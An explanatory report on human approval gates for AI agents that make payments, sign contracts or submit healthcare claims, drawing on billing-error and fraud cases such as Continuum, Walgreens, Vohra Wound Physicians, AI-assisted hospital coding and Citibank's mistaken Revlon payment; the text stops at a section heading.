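# Human confirmation before AI agents pay, sign or submit claims, and the billing errors behind the case for it

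## What is a confirmation gate, and which actions need one?

A confirmation gate is a step at which software holds an AI agent's action until a person approves it. Paying suppliers is a typical use. Coupa (2026), a company that sells purchasing and payment software, reported in August that its Payment Batch Creation Agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks of live use, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The agent now does the clerical work of checking each invoice and grouping the payments. PYMNTS, a trade news outlet that covers payments, reports in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* that a person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves.

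Coupa itself wrote that the agent ran the batches "autonomously", so the word is a poor guide to whether a gate exists.

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software, such as clicking, sending or paying. Definitions vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal. A binding action is one that creates a legal or financial obligation or moves money, such as making a payment, signing a document or submitting an insurance claim. Most of an agent's steps, such as reading an invoice or filling in a payment form, are not binding, but sending the form is.

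Some gates operate outside the agent. Schlacht, in *Approving agent-initiated transfers*, describes one at Sequence, a company whose programming interface lets agents move money. When the agent creates a transfer, Sequence pauses it and returns an approval link, and the money stays in the account until the customer approves. For Google's computer-use model, which operates software by clicking and typing, a separate safety system instead checks each proposed action and can mark it as requiring confirmation. Google's example is a click that accepts a website's cookie banner, which has much lower stakes than a large payment. Since almost any action can be gated, the harder problem is choosing which ones are worth a person's time.

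### Drafting, approving, executing, correcting

A binding action passes through up to four stages. The agent drafts it, a person approves it at the confirmation gate, software executes it, and someone tries to correct any mistake afterwards. A mistake in a draft takes a few minutes to fix, but after execution, fixing it usually requires the cooperation of a bank, supplier or insurer, which sometimes refuses.

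Small firms appear warier of letting AI pay bills than of letting it track them. *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, in which 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills and 21% wanted it to pay them. The gap is modest and may reflect convenience as much as caution.

A US healthcare claim is a request for payment that a provider sends to an insurer or a public programme. It starts with a clinical note, in which a doctor or nurse records what was wrong with the patient and what they did about it. A coder, or increasingly a program, translates the note into standard codes, with one set for diagnoses and another for services. An office visit with an established patient, for example, has five possible codes, and insurers pay more for the more complex visits. Billing for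 a more expensive service than the one given or documented is called upcoding. Billing staff add the patient's details, the date and the charge, and submit the claim electronically, often through an intermediary that checks its format. The insurer's software then compares the claim with the patient's coverage and the payment rules, and pays, reduces or rejects it. The insurer usually sees the codes but not the note, though it can ask for the records later.

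| Action | Drafting | Approving (the gate) | Executing | Correcting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | Agent matches the invoice to the order and fills in payee, amount and date | A person releases the payment | The bank moves the money | The payer asks the bank or supplier to return it |
| Signature | Agent prepares or reviews the contract | The signatory reads the final text and agrees to sign | The signed copy reaches the other party | Both parties amend or cancel the contract |
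| Healthcare claim | Agent proposes codes from the note and fills in the claim | A clinician or biller checks the codes against the note | The claim goes to the insurer | The provider sends a corrected claim and repays any excess |

A claim differs from a payment or a signature in its timing, because the money arrives days or weeks after submission. But the provider makes its statement to the insurer when it submits the claim, so the gate belongs before submission.

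Some products put the gate earlier than the moment of execution. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports on a trial by the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which agents pay already approved invoices through suppliers' own websites. That approval settles whether the business owes the money, but it gives less protection against errors in making the payment. An agent could still pick the wrong invoice on the supplier's site after a person has approved the right one.

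Confirmation gates can move even within one product, such as Anthropic's package for small firms. *Using Claude for your small business* describes a payroll task in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reads the bank balance, open invoices and bills, builds a 30-day cash forecast and stops while the owner decides whether to chase late payers. Claude then drafts the reminders and stops again so the owner can read, edit and approve each one. The owner also decides what to sign. *Introducing Claude for Small Business* likewise says the user approves "before anything sends, posts, or pays", but adds that users may approve the plan first or, when ready, let a task run from end to end. Anthropic does not explain there whether an end-to-end run still stops before a payment, which is the most important detail for an owner who has connected PayPal.

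### What makes an action hard to undo

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that used a web browser, ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For example, searching for shoes is harmless, but completing the purchase can leave the user with the wrong pair, so the agent had to ask the user before buying. OpenAI also ran the agent without its safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

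Those rates come from a model nearly two years old, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The five errors are still instructive because they show that how much harm an error can do is separate from whether it can be undone. The food order cost little, but nobody could take it back. Anyone could have fixed the reminder's date in seconds, but only if they noticed the mistake before the patient missed a dose.

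Binding actions are hard to undo for different reasons. Bank transfers are hard to undo because they can be cancelled or reversed only in limited cases. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a US wire transfer, the sender can generally cancel it only with that bank's agreement and on narrow grounds, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong recipient. The slower ACH network, which carries most US payroll and many supplier payments, allows a reversal within five banking days for a short list of mistakes. Even when a reversal is allowed, the recipient's account may be empty.

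A contract is hard to undo because it gives the other party rights. A business that accepts a supplier's terms can usually leave only through a cancellation clause, with the supplier's consent, or on a legal ground such as a mistake that the supplier knew about.

A healthcare claim is in one respect easier to correct than a payment or a signature, because providers routinely replace and void claims, and the money can be returned. But a claim also carries a certification of accuracy. On the standard paper form for doctors' services, whoever bills a federal programme certifies that the information is true, accurate and complete, and providers who bill Medicare electronically promise the same when they enrol. A later correction fixes the payment but doesn't erase the original statement, and whether that statement brings a penalty is a question of legal responsibility.

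A credit card purchase is easier to reverse. US law gives a consumer 60 days after the statement to dispute a billing error, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, and the consumer can withhold the disputed sum while the card company investigates. But if an agent buys the wrong shoes with its user's permission and the shop delivers what the agent ordered, there may be no billing error, and the user would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

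Published guidance mostly follows this logic. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends letting the agent do as much safe work as it can and pausing it immediately before the action that creates outside risk. The guide sorts actions into three levels. The user must take over for a few steps, such as the last stage of a password change. The agent must ask at the moment of action for others, including confirming financial transactions, taking medical-care actions, and submitting anything that represents the user to a third party. This second level covers payments, signatures and claims. For the rest, such as logging in to a site or uploading a file, permission in the original request is enough.

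IMDA's list is similar. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, including payments, and for high-stakes actions, including those that may trigger liability. It also recommends approval for behaviour that is unusual for the agent and for actions that exceed limits users have set, such as purchases above a certain amount. Healthcare claims fall under the high-stakes category. A test of reversibility alone might let them through without approval, since a provider can always send a corrected claim.

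The two documents leave more room for disagreement over small payments. OpenAI's guide puts every financial transaction behind a gate. IMDA describes one arrangement in which the agent needs approval before making a payment, and a looser one that requires approval only above a set sum. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, reports that both approaches are on the market. Some services ask the customer to check and confirm the agent's proposed action, while others give the agent a prepaid wallet with a capped budget and no approval for each payment. Companies that offer consumer products such as ChatGPT Wallet have to make the same choice. A cap is probably enough for a $15 purchase that the shop will take back. A cap is much harder to defend for a claim, because the amount at stake is a poor measure of the exposure.

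### The older practice of dual approval

Banks and accountants divided binding actions between people long before software could take them. One clerk wrote a cheque and another signed it, or two employees each held half of a vault's combination. British auditors of the late nineteenth century called this internal check. Accountants now call it segregation of duties, and bankers call it the four-eyes principle. The form used for payments is dual approval, in which one person prepares a transaction and a different person releases it. Ripple's *Submit and approve a payment*, the manual for a current payment service, calls these two people by their usual names, "maker" and "checker". The service does not send a payment until the checker approves it.

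The practice served to make fraud harder and to catch mistakes. A clerk who invented a supplier could not pay it without deceiving or recruiting the colleague who had to release the payment. That colleague, who had not typed the figures, might also notice an error the typist had missed.

To illustrate the second purpose, suppose a maker gets one payment in 100 wrong and a checker misses one wrong payment in ten. If the two failures are independent, the share of payments that go out wrong is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if maker and checker both rely on the same outdated price list, the checker misses every error that comes from it.

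PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to a company's email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. Such an agent could receive an invoice, register the supplier, match the order and send the money, jobs that a careful finance department divides among several people. This is dangerous even if the agent is honest, because an outsider with a convincing forged invoice has to fool only one system instead of three or four employees.

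A confirmation gate restores part of the old division, with the agent as maker and a person as checker. It is a weaker version because, in a small firm, the person who approves the action is often the one who gave the agent the task, so nobody checks the instruction. The checker may also see only what the agent has prepared, in which case the checker's errors are no longer independent of the agent's.

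### Single-item and systematic errors

A single-item error is a mistake visible in one transaction, such as a wrong amount or payee. Suppose a supplier bills $1,250.00, the agent drops the decimal point, and the approval screen shows a payment of $125,000. Anyone who compares the screen with the invoice will see the error, and someone who knows the supplier may notice it without the invoice.

A systematic error is a fault repeated across many transactions, each of which may look plausible alone. Suppose a faulty setting in a clinic's billing software causes every routine follow-up visit to be billed at the next more expensive code. A biller who opens one of those claims sees a real patient, a real visit and a code that clinics use every day. To detect the fault, the biller would have to look at many claims together and notice that the clinic has suddenly stopped billing the lower code. An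 approval screen that shows one claim at a time can't reveal that change.

In Coupa's figures, the average payment was about $8,400. A hypothetical 3% overcharge on every payment would add roughly $250 to a typical one, which few approvers would question, and about $600,000 to the five-week total. Approving whole batches might not help, because the average batch held 171 payments worth $1.4 million, and a total that is 3% too high would look much like the total from a busy week.

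Whether an approver can catch a systematic error depends partly on what they can see. A biller who reads the clinical note beside the code can catch a faulty setting on the first claim and have it fixed before it affects the rest. If the biller sees only the code, they will probably approve every claim. When the source document is missing or too long to read for every item, finding a systematic error takes a different check, such as comparing this month's mix of codes with last year's or rereading the notes behind a sample of claims.

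## How has automated billing gone wrong in healthcare?

Billing software submitted healthcare claims without human approval long before AI agents existed. The fullest records of its failures come from cases under the False Claims Act, the US law against knowingly making false claims on government money. Most of these cases end in a settlement, so the public learns what the government alleged but often not whether a court would have agreed. A confirmation step helps only if the people who run it want to find errors, so whether the fault was an accident also matters.

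### A wrong code passed between two programs

Continuum Health Partners ran a network of non-profit hospitals in New York City. Some patients were on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, through the insurer Healthfirst. The state paid Healthfirst a monthly fee to cover these patients, and Healthfirst paid the hospitals. The hospitals had agreed to accept that money as payment in full, apart from some co-payments, so billing Medicaid as well would make the public pay twice.

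Healthfirst also sent the hospitals electronic payment statements, with codes showing whether they could bill anyone else for the same care. According to the judge in *Kane v. Healthfirst* (Ramos, 2015), from 2009 these codes falsely indicated that the hospitals could seek more money from other payers. The problem arose when software translated Healthfirst's codes into the ones that Continuum's billing program used. That program generated bills to Medicaid and sent them automatically, and Medicaid paid many of them.

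New York's state comptroller, who audits public spending, noticed the problem first, and the comptroller's auditors asked Continuum about a small number of the bills in September 2010. The software vendor supplied a patch in December, about two years after the fault began. Continuum had an employee, Robert Kane, work out which other claims were wrong. On 4 February 2011 he emailed managers a spreadsheet of 890 suspect claims and told them it needed more analysis. Continuum dismissed him four days later. About half the claims turned out to be harmless, but the other 444 were wrong and had cost Medicaid more than $800,000, or roughly $1,800 each.

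Continuum repaid five claims that month. Federal law gives providers 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it, but Continuum repaid the rest in more than thirty batches, the last in March 2013. Meanwhile, the comptroller's staff kept finding wrong claims that were already on Kane's list, which Continuum never showed them.

Kane sued as a whistleblower, and in 2016 Continuum and two of the hospitals agreed to pay $2.95 million. They admitted the software fault, the 444 wrong claims, Kane's dismissal and the slow repayment, according to the release published by the New York State Comptroller. Few settlements include such detailed admissions, so the facts of this case are unusually well established.

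Someone approving one of these bills would have seen a real patient, real care and a statement from Healthfirst indicating that Medicaid could be billed. Checking the bill against that statement would not have helped, because the error was in the statement. The approver would have needed to know that a Healthfirst Medicaid patient should almost never produce a second bill to Medicaid. An experienced biller might well have known that and rejected the first bill. But a rule that simple is better left to software, and the vendor's patch was designed to block these bills.

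The overpayments were also the smaller part of the cost. Continuum had repaid them all by 2013, and the $2.95 million was for the delay. By then people had found the fault and one of them had listed the claims, so the failure was in management's response to a warning.

### Prescriptions nobody collected

A pharmacy usually bills the insurer when it fills a prescription, before the customer arrives. If the customer never comes, the pharmacy should put the drug back on the shelf and reverse the claim. Walgreens, one of the largest US pharmacy chains, did not reverse some of these claims from June 2013 to May 2020.

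In its *Settlement Agreement* with Walgreens, the Justice Department attributes the problem to a shortage of storage space. Walgreens configured Intercom Plus, the pharmacy system it had designed in about 1994, to clear unsold orders off each store's server after 29 days, mark them "unaccounted-for" and move them to a central server. Pharmacists could no longer see the orders in their work queue, and Walgreens had no process for reviewing them centrally, so the claims stood and the company kept the money.

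Steven Turck, a former Walgreens pharmacy manager, filed a whistleblower suit in April 2019. In January 2020, Walgreens's compliance department reported a "substantial overpayment" to the government, as an agreement from an unrelated case required. Turck's suit was under seal, so the dates alone don't show whether it prompted the report. Walgreens hired consultants to calculate what it owed, refunded $66.3 million, and changed Intercom Plus across the chain to prevent a recurrence.

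The Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay $106.8M to Resolve Allegations It Billed the Government* (2024) announced the settlement, which counted the earlier refund towards the total, but did not give the number of prescriptions. Walgreens called it "a relatively small number" in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Walgreens Paying $106.8 Million to Settle Prescription Billing Fraud Charges* (2024). Not all of the money relates to the software. A separate Justice Department *Settlement Agreement* for $9 million, which describes no software fault, covers drugs and equipment that Walgreens allegedly billed to Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, and never dispensed between 2009 and 2015.

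Walgreens did not admit liability, but it blamed "a software error" and said it had billed inadvertently. The government contends that Walgreens billed knowingly, which under this law includes reckless disregard of whether a claim is true. That remains an allegation, but the company's own statement supports the basic account of what the software did.

Requiring a person to confirm each claim at billing would have caught none of these errors. A pharmacist checking a claim on the day Walgreens submitted it would have seen a valid prescription that the store had just filled. The claim became wrong weeks later because the software failed to take an action, and confirmation at billing could not have made it do so.

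Walgreens could have prevented this by regularly comparing its records of paid claims and sales, then reversing every claim without a matching sale. An AI agent that pays a deposit or bills in advance, and has to cancel later if plans change, could have the same weakness. Its user could carefully approve the first step and still lose the money if the agent doesn't cancel.

### Software allegedly set up to overbill

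Vohra Wound Physicians sends doctors to nursing homes to treat bedsores and other slow-healing wounds. A common treatment is debridement, the removal of dead or unhealthy tissue. In surgical debridement, the doctor cuts out all of the unhealthy tissue until the wound bleeds. In selective debridement, which is milder, the doctor scrapes unhealthy tissue from the surface. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement. For many nursing-home patients, it pays an outside doctor nothing for selective debridement, because the home already receives a bundled payment that includes it.

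*United States v. Vohra* (2025), the Justice Department's civil complaint against the company and its founder, Dr Ameet Vohra, alleges that the company began a brief trial in late 2014 in which its record-keeping software let doctors record debridement as either surgical or selective. Medicare then started refusing claims for selective debridement and asking for money back. On 4 February 2015 the chief operating officer wrote to colleagues that "we likely can never bill selective codes". About two days later, on Dr Vohra's instructions, the company removed the selective option. For the next eight years, according to the complaint, doctors could record only "debridement", and the software billed every procedure as surgical.

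The software also allegedly wrote much of the medical note, inserting phrases such as "with clean surgical technique" that no doctor had entered. Doctors could record how much dead tissue a wound contained but not how much they had removed, so the software filled in 100%. That affected the bill because Medicare pays one charge for the first 20 square centimetres removed and an add-on charge for each further 20 or part of 20. One 71-year-old man's wound measured between 90 and 108 square centimetres over six weekly treatments. By that rule, each visit would produce four or five add-on charges, however much tissue the doctor had removed. The government counted more than 170,000 add-on claims for which doctors had not recorded how much tissue they removed.

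When a doctor finished the record, the software generated and submitted the claim. Vohra advertised this to recruits as freedom from coding and billing.

A billing clerk who followed the usual advice to check the code against the note would have missed the problem in these claims, because the same software had produced both and they matched. Only the doctor knew what had happened at the bedside. In principle, requiring the doctor to enter on screen which procedure they had performed and how much tissue they had removed could have exposed the problem with the first patient.

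Even that gate would have been weak. The Justice Department alleged that Vohra paid doctors more for better-paid procedures and set targets for how often they performed debridement. The target rose from debriding more than 60% of wounds containing dead tissue in 2016 to 91% by 2020. Managers could put doctors who brought in too little revenue per visit on a list for replacement. Doctors under that pressure would have had strong reasons to press "approve". The executives who would have had to install the gate were also the ones the government accused of removing the choice.

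The company also had warnings, according to the complaint. Its software automatically charged for a separate examination whenever a doctor performed a surgical debridement and noted another wound. Medicare pays for such an examination only if it is significant and separate from the procedure. In June 2016 Dr Vohra wrote that doctors "cannot stop" the software from generating these charges. In 2019 the company hired an outside expert, who reviewed 2,201 of the charges and found that 30.85% were wrong. The government alleged that senior managers received the results, repaid nothing and took no immediate steps to correct the software.

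Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the government brought this case without a whistleblower. Some of its most persuasive evidence came from outside the company's records. Vohra billed for cutting muscle-level tissue out of an 89-year-old man's wound on 11 January 2024, but photographs that other people took the day before and the day after show intact skin. Claims histories also provided evidence. Vohra had billed for 55 surgical debridements on the same man over the previous year, which an approver who saw only the current claim would not have known. Between November 2017 and April 2024, it billed for more than 165,000 visits at which a wound received at least its ninth surgical debridement.

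When the government sued, Vohra Wound Physicians denied wrongdoing. It said its doctors had used independent judgment, the complaint contained factual errors about its software, and Medicare's codes did not clearly distinguish the two procedures. Ambiguous codes could explain why many doctors chose the wrong one, but they are a poorer explanation for software that offered no choice, as the government alleged. No court ruled on that allegation. Vohra and its founder agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million, and the Justice Department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* notes that there was no finding of liability.

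After coming under government scrutiny, Vohra restored the selective option in April 2023, but the government alleged that doctors who wanted it first had to pick a reason for not performing the surgical procedure. An extra step like this can steer people towards the more expensive option even when the right one is on the screen. The settlement also requires Vohra to hire an independent organisation to review its claims and information systems for five years. Inspecting the software suits this kind of case better than asking employees to approve claims, because a reviewer looking at the menu would have seen that an option was missing.

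### The insurers' study of AI-assisted coding

AI now enters healthcare billing at two points. Ambient scribes listen to doctor-patient conversations and write the clinical notes. Coding tools read the notes, test results and other records, and propose billing codes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

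*The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Justice Department's first enforcement action over AI in healthcare, announced in August 2025. Troy Health had used an AI platform to enrol more than 300 Medicare patients in a single day without their knowledge or consent. The argument over AI-assisted coding involves much more money, and its main evidence is statistical.

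The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that about $663 million of inpatient spending "may be tied" to AI coding tools, and that $1.67 billion or more of outpatient spending may be connected with more aggressive coding. The association is a federation of health insurers that cover about one in three Americans, and the analysis came from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that operates under its licence. The evidence that hospital bills are too high therefore comes from the businesses that pay them. Insurers hold the data, so their analysis is worth considering, but their stake in the result is a reason to look closely at the method.

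The study itself, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covers only inpatient care and contains neither headline total, so it doesn't support the outpatient figure, which is the larger of the two. The association also describes $22 million in extra maternity spending as the cost of one year, but the study reports that amount for its whole three-year period.

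Insurers usually pay a hospital one sum per admission, based on the group into which the patient's diagnoses fall. Many groups have more expensive tiers for patients with complications. A single extra diagnosis can move an admission up a tier even if the patient receives no extra treatment. Wennberg and colleagues took admissions from April 2022 to March 2025 that could fall into more than one tier and counted how many the hospitals had coded as complex. They then estimated what admissions in 2024–25 would have cost if the share coded as complex had stayed at its 2022–23 level, and treated the difference as the cost of more intensive coding. By their estimate, inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and coding accounted for about a fifth of the rise.

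This calculation separates changes in coding from changes in price, but it can't show why the coding changed. Sicker patients, more complete notes and inflated codes would all raise the complex share. The paper therefore examines anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, because this diagnosis often requires a transfusion, which would appear in the claims.

| Share of admissions | Fast-growing hospitals, spring 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Other hospitals, early 2025 |
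|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types: complex code | 46.8% | 59.8% | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Maternity: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Maternity: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first row, the fast-growing hospitals are the 10% with the biggest rise in complex codes. In the other two rows, they are hospitals where the share of maternity patients with an anaemia code grew by about 30% or more. The groups were chosen for their growth, so some gap between the columns was bound to appear. The transfusion rates are more informative. Anaemia codes tripled in the fast-growing hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

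One of the insurers then checked patients' charts at a hospital system where coding had risen unusually fast. The share of its maternity admissions with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The insurer's reviewers, working with an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the maternity cases they audited met established criteria for the diagnosis. This is the study's best evidence that many of the codes were wrong, because it relies on medical records rather than on the absence of treatment. But the audit covered one extreme case and was done by the insurer paying the claims, so the 20% figure can't be generalized to other hospitals.

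The link to AI is the weakest part. Wennberg and colleagues observed that coding rose while hospitals were adopting AI tools, and they listed press releases in which vendors announced new customers, but they did not compare hospitals before and after adoption. The association adds that one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at others in the same state, but a single hospital is weak evidence. Wennberg and colleagues also note that federal inspectors found a similar drift towards more expensive codes in Medicare between 2014 and 2019, when humans did most of the coding. AI may well have sped up the drift, but the published evidence doesn't establish how much of the $663 million, if any, is due to AI.

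### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals argue that the earlier bills were too low. Shawn Stack, a director at HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, said in its *Payer study* (2026) that AI tools often find conditions that were already in the record but that doctors had described badly or coders had missed. Billing for a condition the patient had is legitimate, even if the hospital failed to bill for it last year. Stack also objected to the transfusion test, because doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation instead.

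He is right that a missing transfusion doesn't disprove the diagnosis, and the insurers' own numbers partly support his argument. The fast-growing hospitals started with an anaemia rate of 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere. If they had been overlooking cases, better notes should have brought them up to about 8%, which would account for roughly half of their increase. But their rate rose to 12.3%, and it is harder for better notes to explain why they ended up so far above everyone else. The other hospitals may still be missing cases, but the chart audit counts against this, at least at the hospital system where the insurer carried it out.

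The American Hospital Association (AHA) argues more broadly in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital cases have become more complex because patients are older and sicker and easier cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Its own analysis found that a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. This could explain a slow national rise, but it fits less well with a jump concentrated in a tenth of hospitals, and an ageing population has little effect on maternity wards.

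The AHA also points out that insurers face similar accusations. Insurers that run private Medicare plans receive more money for members with more recorded illnesses, and the AHA cites lawsuits against two large insurers in 2026 over alleged upcoding, one of which ended in a settlement. This suggests that coding tends to drift towards whatever pays more, no matter who does it, but it doesn't show that hospitals' codes are right.

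A separate study, Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, examined outpatient visits at six large hospitals and health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. According to HFMA's summary, visits shifted towards more expensive codes at all six between 2018 and 2024, though by different amounts. The analysts thought fraud unlikely because it would require some kind of conspiracy between unrelated health systems or their suppliers. They suggested that doctors had previously billed too little, partly for fear of the False Claims Act.

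That is a reasonable argument against fraud, but it doesn't rule out error. Continuum billed Medicaid twice without anyone there conspiring to do it. If several hospitals buy tools that are slightly biased towards the higher code, their bills will all rise without anyone intending it.

Commercial incentives make such a bias toward overbilling plausible. Wennberg and colleagues collected vendors' advertising, which includes claims that a coding tool returns five dollars for every dollar spent and that a scribe brings in $13,000 a year per clinician. A tool can produce those returns legitimately by finding conditions that coders missed, but a vendor that sells its product on extra revenue has less reason to look for codes that a hospital should remove. These tools therefore fall between Continuum's accident and the scheme alleged at Vohra, because a hospital may want accurate bills and still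 buy software whose mistakes are mostly in its favour.

Human approval does little to correct this one-sidedness if the tool only proposes additions. Suppose it suggests 1,000 extra diagnoses, 200 of them lack support in the record, and reviewers catch half of those. The hospital then submits 100 unsupported diagnoses, and every one that affects the payment raises it. Coders working without the tool also make mistakes, but some of theirs lower the bill. To correct the imbalance, the tool would have to flag doubtful codes already on the claim as well as missing ones.

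Each suggestion can also look sensible on its own. A coder reviewing one maternity claim would see that a woman had lost blood while giving birth, that her blood count had fallen and that the proposed diagnosis was anaemia. Whether the diagnosis is justified depends on clinical criteria that the coder may not be qualified to apply. The rise from 2.9% to 23.5% is obvious only to someone who counts the claims.

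The AHA says that human validation "remains essential" and that hospitals maintain strong auditing programmes. If so, many hospitals already have something like a confirmation gate for codes, which makes the chart audit more troubling. If the insurer's reviewers were right, either nobody at that hospital system checked most of the unsupported anaemia codes, or someone checked and approved them. The published audit doesn't show which, and the difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on human approval.

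So far, the most visible new controls come from insurers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wants to use claims data to spot unusual trends and to set clearer expectations for hospitals that use AI. Some insurers automatically reduce payment for expensive codes, and the AHA says they do so without reading the records. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop it held with hospitals, insurers and technology companies, describes these cuts as across the board and their effect as still unknown. It also warns that AI-assisted coding could raise spending even when every code is accurate. An approver would then have no error to catch, and the dispute would be about how much insurers should pay for each code.

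## What do large payment and billing errors in other sectors show?

Continuum's software billed Medicaid without anyone approving the bills, so that case can't show what an approver would have noticed. Banks, however, have required approval of large payments for decades. When Citibank's approval procedure failed in 2020, a trial established what each of the three approvers saw and believed.

The best-documented errors outside healthcare came from people entering data or from conventional software following fixed rules. No public record shows that an AI agent caused any of them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents make mistakes. They do show which mistakes approvers miss and how the money is recovered.

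### Citibank pays off Revlon's loan

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, which paid off the rest of the loan three years early. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

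Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a new one that day. In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the exchange as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, the sum originally borrowed, to a "wash account" that kept the money inside the bank.

Flexcube sent every payment by wire unless the user overrode that default. According to Citibank's manual, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to override it. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL.

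Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, which it called "six-eye" review. The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, emailed the checker at 5:45 p.m. that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and passed the same description to a senior manager in Delaware. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account.

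The checker then took the final steps, and a warning appeared that funds "will be sent out of the bank". The warning didn't include the amount or distinguish interest from principal. The checker clicked "YES" because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

No one noticed the error that evening, even though screenshots produced afterwards showed both $7.8 million and $894 million as "Amount Paid". The maker assumed the larger sum had gone to the wash account. The checker found the error at about nine the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's incoming and outgoing payments. The team at first blamed a technical fault, and Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m.

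At Citibank, all three people who approved the payment misunderstood the software in the same way. The second and third approvals could have caught a typing mistake, but they gave almost no protection against a misunderstanding that all three shared.

A better screen would probably have helped more than a fourth approver. Everyone involved knew that only interest should leave the bank, so a warning that $902 million was about to go to 315 lenders would have been hard to misread. BTW Media argues for an automatic check that compares the money received with the money going out. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough for the interest, so the payment exceeded the funds by almost $894 million. An automatic check is the stronger safeguard because it works even if nobody understands the three fields. A limit on payment size would have been less useful at a bank that makes very large payments every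 day.

### Two years to get the money back

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million, but ten others, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in such poor condition that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank had therefore accidentally repaid in full a debt on which these lenders could have lost most of their money.

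Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the case in New York, ruled in February 2021 that the lenders could keep the money. He called the payment "one of the biggest blunders in banking history", Banking Dive reported, but applied a rule known as discharge for value. Under this rule, a creditor may keep money it is owed, even if a third party sent it by mistake, as long as the creditor didn't know of the mistake or cause it by misrepresentation. The payments matched, to the cent, what Revlon owed each lender.

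The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022 for two reasons. The loan was not yet due, so the lenders had no right to repayment that day, and they had seen enough warning signs that they should have suspected a mistake. For example, Revlon had given no notice of early repayment and was widely thought to be insolvent. An administrator at one of the firms wrote early on 12 August expressing surprise at the full repayment. None of the ten managers called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment.

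Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December. By then it had recovered about three quarters of the mistaken payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). A court eventually ruled in the bank's favor, but the bank had spent two years in litigation over a payment that took less than an hour to prepare and approve.

US regulators fined Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, $400 million in October 2020 and ordered it to improve its controls. The regulators were addressing long-standing weaknesses, and public records don't show how much the Revlon payment, made around the same time, contributed to the fine.

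Citi has mostly described its remedy as better software. Its finance chief attributed the error to "manual steps" in loan processing, according to American Banker's *Citi using Revlon snafu to fix risk management*. In a later filing, reported in BloombergQuint's *Citi Says Revlon Debacle Shows Loan Operations Need Overhaul*, Citi described the payment as further evidence that it needed to upgrade its loan operations. It has since moved its wholesale lending to a platform that automates more of the work. Citi also says it has automated controls against large mistaken payments, but BTW Media points out that it has not published the controls' rules or any test results.

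After the 2021 ruling, lenders and borrowers also added "erroneous payment clauses" to their loan agreements, according to Thomson Reuters. These clauses require lenders to return money sent to them by accident. They make mistaken payments easier to correct but don't prevent them.

### Errors in the trillions

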